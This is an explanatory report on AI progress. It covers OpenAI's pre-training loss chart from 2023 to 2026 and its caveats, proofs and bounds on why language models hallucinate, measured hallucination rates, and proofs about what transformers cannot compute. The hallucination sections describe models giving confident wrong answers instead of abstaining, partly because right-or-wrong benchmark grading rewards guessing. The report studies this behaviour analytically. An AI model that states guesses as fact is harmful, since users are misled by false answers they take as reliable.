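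The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called the loss a good candidate for tracking progress. Thezvi reads the chart as showing little change in the loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. It had fallen far by GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model has gone lower. So most of the fall since GPT-4 happened within about a year.

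GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released fourteen months later, and thezvi treats GPT-4.5 as the exception to the flat stretch. It therefore seems to have had the lowest loss of any model OpenAI released before 2026, even though it was at the centre of reports that scaling had hit a wall. That counts against the idea that more pre-training had stopped working, but it doesn't show that the tenfold increase in compute improved the model as much as the old scaling curves predicted.

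GPT-4.5 may have disappointed users partly because, by early 2025, they could compare it with reasoning models, which had gone through much more reinforcement learning. As the previous section described, some of the benefit of better pre-training appears only after reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.5 was released without long chains of thought.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The explanation doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, so the fall could reflect much larger training runs, much more efficient ones, or both. Pachocki had already told reporters at the launch of GPT-5.5 that the last two years had been "surprisingly slow", according to Natural 20's *I would say, like, I think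 the last two years have* (2026). The remark fits the flat stretch, though he may have meant AI progress in general.

### A small sample of one company's code

The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase. The Hindustan Times describes it as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Questions from public benchmarks spread across the web and end up in training data, so a model can do well on them because it has seen them before. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for training models, says the GPT-4.5 team relied on internal code to avoid this problem.

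But code is only one kind of text, and if a developer puts more of it into the training mix, the loss on code can fall even if the model gets no better at anything else. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) gives the share of code in the mix as an example of the unglamorous choices that can still improve pre-training. Pachocki warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on, and suggests comparing those models with modern ones on general text. Comparing models from 2023 to 2026 on general text would also be useful. If the loss on ordinary prose were also flat and then fell steeply, a change in the mix would be an unlikely explanation.

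The sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi, who reports Ord's concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible.

Chance is a weak explanation for a large fall in loss across several models in a row, because every model is tested on the same passages. An unusually difficult file raises the loss of all of them, so its effect largely cancels out in a comparison between two models. A small sample can still be unrepresentative, for instance if most of it comes from a few projects in one programming language. Microsoft used the same text, so its result can't show whether the sample is representative, but it does show that another company's model can reach a similar loss.

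### The change of tokenizer

thezvi notes a more specific concern, that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and the later o4-mini use o200k, which has about twice as many, according to OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models.

A larger vocabulary usually contains longer tokens, so the same file needs fewer of them. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and GPT-4's loss averages 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 910, but its loss per token is higher, at 0.96.

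A model that scored 0.91 with the new tokenizer would have a total loss of about 865. That improvement is more than half as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the chart would show a flat line. The 5% saving in tokens is hypothetical, and the true figure for OpenAI's code could be smaller.

Failing to correct for the change of tokenizer would therefore make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was. It would not explain why models that share the new tokenizer differ so little from one another, and it would explain the drop in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says MAI-2's score is directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's because MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI.

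Losses are harder to compare between companies because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suleyman suggests using bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, a length that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

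### The unknown floor

Pachocki says that nobody knows the irreducible loss of the test text. It can't be higher than the lowest loss measured, though, and later models scored well below 0.91 on the same code. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 therefore had not reached the irreducible loss, so reaching it can't explain why the loss held steady for almost three years.

Returns to compute are hard to judge from the raw losses because the size of the later improvement depends heavily on where the floor lies. If the floor is 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the reducible loss. If it is 0.7, the same fall removed 71%. At the rate in the Chinchilla formula, a 37% reduction would take about 20 times as much effective compute, and a 71% reduction about 4,000 times as much. That formula describes web text, so neither multiple is an estimate of how much more effective compute OpenAI used.

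OpenAI's essay also argues that progress on the loss will appear to slow near the floor, while smaller reductions will bring larger leaps in intelligence. This may be right, but it makes the loss harder to use as evidence. If the loss stops falling, the method could have stopped working or the model could be close to perfect prediction. Without an independent estimate of the floor, we couldn't tell which from the loss alone.

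### Progress that the loss leaves out

Pachocki acknowledges that chain of thought does not lower a base model's loss. The test measures how well the model predicts existing code one token at a time, without reasoning first. The chart therefore does not show OpenAI's main advances of 2024 and 2025, which were models that reason before they answer.

The models could therefore quickly become more useful even if pre-training loss stayed flat. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with 50% success, was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. thezvi attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reasoning and other post-training, with GPT-4.5 again the exception.

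Pachocki nonetheless presents pre-training as the main source of new abilities. He says OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He also attributes new cybersecurity abilities to losses below 0.8. He concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

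The timing is suggestive, but other things improved along with the loss. thezvi asks how much of the correlation reflects everything getting better over time. One could test this by giving two base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and inference compute, then comparing them on the mathematics. OpenAI's account describes a change of model in ordinary use, where the loss, reinforcement learning and inference compute may all have changed together. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate.

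### Loss by date and loss by compute

The chart plots loss against date. Raschka takes it as proof that pre-training has not reached a plateau, but says he would still love to see the same plot against training compute. That plot would show how much loss falls as compute increases.

By the product in the first section, a flat stretch means either that each tenfold increase in effective compute brought little improvement or that there were few such increases. The evidence on inputs favours the second explanation. OpenAI made one large jump in pre-training, to GPT-4.5, and loss seems to have fallen. It then released GPT-5, which Epoch thinks took less compute than GPT-4.5, and the GPT-5 series' loss stayed near GPT-4's until 2026.

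This account is incomplete because the chart covers only models that OpenAI released and one that it still uses internally. If the company trained other large models and abandoned them because they were disappointing, their losses are missing from the chart. Several failed runs would make the flat stretch look much more like a technical obstacle, even if OpenAI later overcame it.

The evidence supports a fairly narrow version of what people said in 2024, that pre-training brought little measurable gain on this text for most of the models OpenAI released between 2023 and 2025. The fall in 2026 refutes the broader claim that pre-training had run out, unless that fall came mostly from a change in the training mix. Sutskever's prediction that pre-training "as we know it" would end is harder to judge, because OpenAI credits research as well as compute. If new methods produced most of the improvement,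 he was partly right about where the next gains would come from.

OpenAI's losses cannot show whether pre-training followed the same pattern at its rivals. Scores on the Epoch AI capability index hint at a wider lull. The best score for a model without reasoning rose only from 126.2 in March 2023 to 127.6 in April 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus held the record for part of that time. But the margins of error are several points wide, and the scores reflect later training as well as pre-training. Microsoft has published only one loss, which is not enough to establish a trend.

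Anthropic would be the most useful comparison, because the acceleration that METR found there began shortly before OpenAI's loss started to fall. Training losses for Anthropic's successive models could show whether better pre-training methods contributed to that acceleration. Anthropic recently listed its shares, and thezvi thinks securities rules probably prevent it from publishing such figures before 14 December.

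## Proofs that hallucination cannot be eliminated, and measured hallucination rates

A falling loss would not show that models will stop stating falsehoods. Several papers claim to prove that some false statements will remain no matter how large models become. These papers make different assumptions and define hallucination differently, so an objection that refutes one proof may not apply to another.

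### A truth built to contradict every model

The broadest proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). It replaces the real world with a "formal world", in which a function f gives the single correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input. A wrong output counts whether or not it sounds plausible, so a misspelt word counts as much as an invented court case.

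The proof asks only that a model be computable, meaning that a program can produce its output for any input in finite time. It adapts an argument that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List the models in some set that a program can enumerate, such as all those that run within a certain kind of time limit. Give each stage of each model's training its own place in the list.
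2. List all possible inputs. They are finite strings of characters, so a program can go through them one by one.
3. Picture a table with a row for each model and a column for each input, and write each model's outputs in its row.
4. Go down the diagonal, and define the correct answer to each input as something other than the output found there.

Here is a small example, in which the correct answer is always one more than the number on the diagonal.

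| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 7 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **9** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 9 | **2** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Model 1 is wrong on input 1, model 2 on input 2, and model 3 on input 3. Model 3 is right on input 1, but the proof requires only one error per model. Adding parameters or data doesn't prevent this, because the improved model was already in the list.

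A single error might be harmless, so Xu and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which the correct answer to the nth input differs from the outputs of the first n models in the list. The thousandth model is then wrong on every input from the thousandth onwards, and every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. A final version covers any single computable model by listing only that model's training stages.

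Under the truth constructed in the stronger version, GPT-3 and the best model of 2026 would each be right on only a finite number of inputs, which shows how little that truth resembles the questions people ask. The theorem establishes that no model can learn every computable truth, but not that a model must fail on any particular one, such as the list of the world's capital cities.

Xu and colleagues get from the formal world to the real one by arguing that the first is part of the second. That works against somebody who expects a language model to solve every computable problem. It has much less force against somebody who wants correct answers about tax law. (They also list tasks that take more steps than a time-limited model can perform, but those concern computation, as does Sikka and Sikka's later argument about transformers.)

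The proof formally counts "I don't know" as an error, because each input has one correct output. In their discussion, though, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions. Their argument applies once a model answers a question from outside its training data.

They also exempt models that consult databases or other outside knowledge, because such models learn about the truth from something besides training examples. How much this helps depends on the tool. A model with a calculator is still a single computable program, so one could define the correct answers to differ from the ones it gives. This is impossible when the model looks up the correct answer in a reference work, because the answer it finds is already the correct one.

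### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Suppose a model answers every prompt of up to 10,000 words correctly and every longer one wrongly. It fails on infinitely many possible inputs, but if only one in a million of the prompts it receives is longer than 10,000 words, its error rate is one in a million.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. They strengthen the diagonal result by showing that there is a single truth on which every computable model fails for infinitely many inputs. Such a truth can't be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model without errors. They then prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the truth is and whatever people tend to ask, given enough correct training examples.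 The two results are compatible because a model can fail on infinitely many inputs that, even taken together, rarely occur.

The model in the proof memorises every question and answer it sees in training. It repeats the stored answer when a question recurs and otherwise returns an empty reply. With enough data, it will have seen nearly all the short questions, and very long ones are rare.

However, "enough data" is an enormous amount. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible prompts of exactly 20 characters using only lower-case letters and spaces, while Olmo 3's training mix had 5.9 × 10¹² tokens. Suzuki and colleagues show that in the worst case no method needs much less data, unless it assumes something about the structure of language. They also assume that all the training answers are acceptable and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions.

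The theorem rules out the diagonal argument as an explanation for the errors that users see, though it gives no reason to expect negligible error rates from real models. If a chatbot invents a citation, the cause lies in its data or algorithms, which developers can change. A useful lower limit has to specify how often a model will be wrong.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a limit of that kind for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Facts that a model can work out, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, are not arbitrary. The proof uses assumptions that favor the model: every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, and the world doesn't change.

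*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the argument with an example in which 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once.

In 20% of cases, removing a random mention of a birthday from the training text leaves no other mention of that birthday. The next birthday somebody writes about is in roughly the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that the training text never mentioned it. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

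The next step uses calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. Pre-training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in real text. If 20% of the birthdays in new text did not appear in the training text, a calibrated model will give about 20% of its probability to unseen birthdays.

But the model cannot distinguish true unseen birthdays from false ones. For each person, one date is correct and 364 are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements, and about a fifth of the birthdays the model generates will be wrong.

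Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound takes the share of facts seen once and subtracts three corrections. One is for poor calibration, and another becomes small when there is a lot of training data. The third is 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. For lunches this ratio is tiny, because people could have eaten so many other things in so many other places. For birthdays it is 1/364, which makes the correction about 0.8 and the bound useless. The 2025 paper proves a tighter version, which also allows for prompts and for training text that includes "I don't know". For birthdays it becomes

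hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With s at 20% and N at 100 million, the hallucination rate is at least 18% minus δ.

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so making the model bigger doesn't lower the limit. More text lowers it only if the share of facts seen once falls. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections this share stays roughly constant as the collection grows, presumably because new text adds rare facts as well as repeating old ones.

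The same argument does not explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Titles of published articles, for example, usually appear in several places, yet language models had become notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity might cause these errors. Better models could reduce them.

Kalai and Vempala say their paper should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, despite its title. Their lower bound on the hallucination rate subtracts a term for miscalibration, so a model can hallucinate less by moving probability from guessed birthdays to "I don't know". The model then predicts text less well, because people who write about a birthday usually state it, but its answers are more truthful. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement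 learning, which is the kind of change this account predicts.

### Recognising a true statement and producing one

Kalai and Vempala's proof covers only arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues extended it to errors in general by showing that, for a calibrated model, producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from real text and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are M possible falsehoods, count a statement as "judged valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/M. The theorem relates the model's score on the test to the rate at which it generates errors:

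error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/M − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ again measures miscalibration as the gap between how much of the model's output and how much of real text lies above the 1/M threshold.

The proof is short. A model can fail the test by accepting falsehoods or by rejecting truths:

- Suppose it accepts a fraction a of the M falsehoods. Each of these has a probability above 1/M, so together they make up more than a fraction a of what the model generates.
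- Suppose the truths it rejects make up a fraction b of real text. A calibrated model then generates statements from below the threshold about a fraction b of the time. Valid statements can account for at most V/M of that, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of 1/M or less. The rest must be false.

The falsehoods in the first case lie above the threshold and those in the second lie below it, so the two amounts add up to at least a + b − V/M − δ. Each type of statement makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is (a + b)/2, which explains the factor of two. If possible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, a calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of the test will generate errors at least 20% of the time.

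Pre-training tends to make δ small because it adjusts the model to reduce the loss. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities down or up would reduce the loss.

This result connects hallucinations to the usual reasons classifiers make mistakes. Sometimes there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, and sometimes the model is not good enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the single D. The limit the proof sets for each model depends on how well that model can separate truth from falsehood, and a better method can improve that ability.

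This result also does not rule out a system that avoids hallucination by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to any question that neither can answer. It never hallucinates, although it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

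A chatbot that can say only what is in its database has limited use. To be more useful, a model has to answer many questions without being certain, so it needs to identify which of its answers are unreliable. Earlier research that both papers cite suggests that this is often possible, because a model's internal activations and its inconsistency across related questions help to reveal its errors. But a model that answers whenever it is 90% confident will still make mistakes, even if its confidence is perfectly accurate. Developers can lower the error rate by having the model abstain more often, but it will then answer fewer questions.

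### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Models often guess even if they can learn to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way people grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

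Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability p of being right expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is positive only when p is above 75%. With a confidence of 80% it should answer, for an expected gain of 0.2 points. With 60% it should abstain, because answering would lose it 0.6 points on average.

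The choice of rule makes a large difference to real results. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The table also gives their scores per 100 questions under three penalties.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% | 0% |
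| Wrong | 75% | 26% | 0% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% | 100% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| Score with a 1-point penalty | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | −201 | −56 | 0 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With any of the penalties in the table, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores much higher, though a model that never answered would outscore both. The comparison is a little unfair to o4-mini, which was not told of any penalty and might have guessed less if it had been.

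*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of the research, tested what happens when models know the scoring rule. It tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would have had a reason to reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty.

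The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still answered far too often. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points. A negative score at a 3-point penalty means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct, the level above which the rule made answering worthwhile. Telling a model when to abstain is evidently not enough if it overestimates its chance of being right.

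The experiment shows that ordinary grading can penalise a useful safeguard, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from developers pursuing accuracy scores. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing the results.

### Undecidable questions and finite memory

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) collects many of these arguments and combines them with surveys of other weaknesses, such as trouble with long documents. Its diagonal theorem restates the one by Xu and colleagues. Its proof that every model fails infinitely often contains a small error. The proof should return to each model repeatedly, but it chooses the model with the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it reaches each model only once. The claim is still true, because Xu and colleagues prove it correctly.

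They also use the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If a language model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of the correct answers for those programs would produce a program that solved the halting problem. So the model must be wrong about infinitely many. Suzuki and colleagues credit an earlier argument from the halting problem to Banerjee and colleagues.

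The theorem assumes that the model must always answer yes or no. A model that says it can't tell whether a difficult program will stop hasn't said anything false. Mohsin and colleagues reasonably count such a refusal as a sign of incompleteness, but that is a different fault from hallucination.

Another argument is based on memory. A model stored in c bits is one of at most about 2ᶜ possible models, while the number of possible truths grows without limit as inputs get longer, so some truths will not fit. This is correct, but the limit can be very high. At 16 bits per parameter, Olmo 3's 32 billion parameters take up about 5 × 10¹¹ bits. A birthday needs about 8.5 bits, so the parameters could in principle hold some 60 billion birthdays if they held nothing else and wasted no space. Real models store facts much less efficiently and have to store a lot besides facts like these.

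Mohsin and colleagues also estimate how many examples a model needs to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts. Their estimate grows slightly faster than m, which is plausible, but it also grows as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error rate. That looks too pessimistic for error-free training data. If all the facts are equally common, a model will probably have seen every fact after roughly m ln m examples and can then answer all of them correctly. Learning is harder in the case Kalai and Vempala studied, where some facts are so rare that they appear once or not at all even in a huge training set.

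Mohsin and colleagues infer from the infinite set of failures that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The reply by Suzuki and colleagues applies directly to that inference.

### A ceiling set by missing information

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, objects that the diagonal proofs don't say how much failure to expect on a given task. His alternative is a "reliability ceiling":

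R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

X is the model's input, usually the prompt, and Y is the output the user wants. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone reads the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table at "the Italian place we liked". Eight restaurants are equally likely before the request, so there are three bits of uncertainty. Two of them are Italian, so the request leaves one bit. It has removed two of the three bits, so the ceiling is 2/3.

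The proof uses the fact that processing cannot create information about something the model has never observed. The model turns the prompt into an internal representation, then turns that representation into an answer. Each step can lose information about which restaurant the user meant, but neither can add any. This is true for models of every architecture and size.

Despite its name, the ceiling is not an accuracy rate. With two equally likely restaurants left, R* is 2/3, but no model can pick the right one more than half the time.

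Majumdar divides the gap between the ceiling and 1 into a part that more context could close and a part that is subjective. If the assistant can look at the user's old bookings, the uncertainty about the restaurant disappears. More context can't do the same for "write a moving poem", because readers disagree about what is moving. He says proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs have no gap. Factual questions have one, but search or other added context can in principle close it completely.

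Majumdar's theory sets no permanent limit on the errors that people usually call hallucinations. Under this theory, scale is the wrong remedy when the prompt lacks information, but retrieval, tools or a question to the user can help. For example, the assistant can avoid a false statement by asking which restaurant the user meant. The permanent gap applies to tasks such as creative writing, where departing from somebody's preferred output isn't a falsehood.

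As an illustration, Majumdar compares the best scores on published benchmarks. On mathematics tests where the top models score nearly the same, their scores are also nearly perfect. On most writing tests, the top scores are close together but well below the maximum. This fits the theory, although disagreement among graders or similar training at different companies could produce the same pattern. Among factual tests, he finds that models' scores are still diverging on SimpleQA but have converged well below the maximum on two more ambiguous tests.

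### What the measured rates show

A published "hallucination rate" may be the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions, of the questions the model attempted, or of the questions it failed to answer correctly. On SimpleQA, these three rates are 26%, 54% and 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, and 75%, 76% and 99% for o4-mini. Rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare, and it is better to track change over time on a single test.

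OpenAI's early results on SimpleQA suggested that both size and reasoning would help. In *Introducing SimpleQA*, which tested models without web access, GPT-4o and o1-preview answered more questions correctly than their smaller counterparts, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini. The two o1 models declined to answer more often than the two GPT-4o models, and OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise when it doesn't know something.

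The next generation of reasoning models did not continue this trend. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, the company's test of questions about public figures. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI said o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct and more incorrect ones. It attributed the results for o4-mini, which got only 36% right, to small models containing less knowledge.

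o3's higher hallucination rate therefore doesn't show that it had learned less about the world than o1. A model can gain knowledge and still become a less trustworthy source if it also attempts more questions.

GPT-5-thinking-mini changed in the opposite direction. Out of every 100 questions, it abstained on 51 more than o4-mini did, gave 2 fewer correct answers, and gave 49 fewer wrong ones. Greater knowledge can't explain the drop in errors, because correct answers also fell slightly. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to abstain mainly where it would have been wrong, though the two models also differ in other ways.

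Strong models released within a few months of each other in 2026 could still differ by more than a factor of two in how often they guessed. The blog Live in the Future lists results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The developers have since replaced all three models, so these figures describe the first half of the year.

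GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest, or about 37% of the whole test. If it had known as much but guessed only as readily as Claude Opus 4.7, it would have gotten about 15% of the test wrong. It would have needed to answer 82% of the questions correctly to reach 15% without guessing less readily.

Scale and abstention can both lower the number of false answers, but the evidence for abstention is stronger. Larger models tend to answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to get wrong. These results give no evidence that scale by itself makes a model less likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer, and the published comparisons change training methods along with size. Search tools help a model find more answers, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails. Some questions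 have answers that no model could find, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public, and a model can avoid a false statement on those only by declining to answer.

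## Proofs about what transformers cannot compute

A model can fail because its training text lacks a fact, such as someone's birthday. It can also fail when it has every fact it needs, because working out the answer takes more steps than it performs. Proofs about this second kind of failure depend on how transformers are built, while the diagonal argument covers every computer program.

A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers, which is the same for easy and hard questions. Sikka and Sikka (2025) measured this in *Hallucination Stations* using Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations for any 17-token prompt, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the answer to a quadratic word problem. This count is close to what the rule of two operations per parameter per token predicts.

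Most of those operations happen in parallel. Within a layer, a chip can process every position in the prompt at once, so the number of operations that must wait for an earlier result depends mainly on the number of layers. Larger models have only somewhat more layers. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28, and the version with 32 billion parameters has 64.

### Constant depth and the shell game

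Computer scientists describe this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between an input and the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve under three conditions:

- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

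Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that the number of bits in each internal value grows at most logarithmically with the input's length, which gives enough bits to identify any position in the text. Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, which is more restrictive for very long inputs. For the proof, they build a circuit that imitates the transformer. Each layer's arithmetic needs only a fixed depth, and the number of layers is fixed, so the whole circuit has a fixed depth.

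The shell game probably lies outside TC⁰. Somebody lines up five cups and swaps them two at a time, and the player has to say where each cup ends up. The order of the swaps matters, so counting them is not enough. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmo Hybrid* that attention can gather information about all the swaps at once but cannot combine it in a way that fully accounts for their order. A network could apply one swap per layer, but it would then need more layers for a longer game. Tracking the values of variables through a computer program is difficult for the same reason.

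Nobody has proved that the shell game is outside TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) states that nobody even knows whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Few computer scientists expect TC⁰ to contain them all.

Even if the shell game is outside TC⁰, a transformer could handle fairly long games. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps need about 10 rounds and a million need about 20, and those rounds might fit into a few dozen layers. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their result applies only to sufficiently long inputs and that a transformer may solve short cases easily.

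They also suggest that the limit comes from the parallelism that makes training efficient. Developers can train transformers on trillions of tokens because the chips process many positions in parallel. Replacing the transformer with an equally parallel network would probably leave a similar limit.

### Finding a grandmother with one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied a task closer to ordinary use. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of many children, and then the mothers of those women. It includes the facts that John's mother is Helen and that Helen's mother is Ruth. To name John's grandmother, a model has to compose two functions, by finding John's mother and then her mother.

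Peng and colleagues prove that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

Here n is the number of people in each generation. H is the number of attention heads, the units in a layer that each draw on the text separately. Each head outputs d numbers of p bits each.

The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace knows every child's mother, Faye knows every woman's mother, and Xavier has to name John's grandmother. Grace and Faye may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen is the woman who matters, so she has to send her whole list. There are nⁿ possible lists, and distinguishing among them takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, two different lists will produce the same message, and Xavier will sometimes be wrong.

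The same limit applies to a single layer. Each head computes a weighted average over the text, and Faye's list contributes only d + 1 numbers to it. The weights depend on the word "John", because the layer has not yet computed that Helen is the relevant person. Together, the heads therefore have H(d + 1)p bits to represent the list.

Llama-3.1-8B, another Meta model, has 32 heads per layer with 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, that makes about 66,000 bits, so the theorem applies once each generation has more than about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people per generation and mothers assigned at random, the layer would be wrong at least 17% of the time.

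But Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the argument fails for even two layers, because the first can find Helen and the second can look up her mother. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only one layer. They also point out that, by the same reasoning, a single layer couldn't answer "where was Einstein born?" from a long list of birthplaces if the answer had to appear at the last token. Ordinary models routinely look up such facts, so the theorem has little bearing on them.

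In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the approach to any number of layers without relying on an unproven conjecture. They showed that a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if the prompt is long enough. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that for Qwen-2.5-7B, the required number of tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits.

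Peng and colleagues also give an argument about transformers with many layers, but this one rests on conjectures. A transformer's single pass needs very little working memory, so it probably cannot evaluate an arbitrary circuit of arithmetic operations. They suggest that this limit helps explain why models had trouble multiplying long numbers, but it doesn't, because multiplication is much easier than evaluating arbitrary circuits and lies inside TC⁰.

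### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

A paper by Vishal Sikka and his son Varin, of Stanford University, makes a broader claim, which reached a wide audience in early 2026 through an article in Wired. Briefly's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up* carried part of it. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of Infosys who now runs an AI services company, said of AI agents, "There is no way they can be reliable." An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision.

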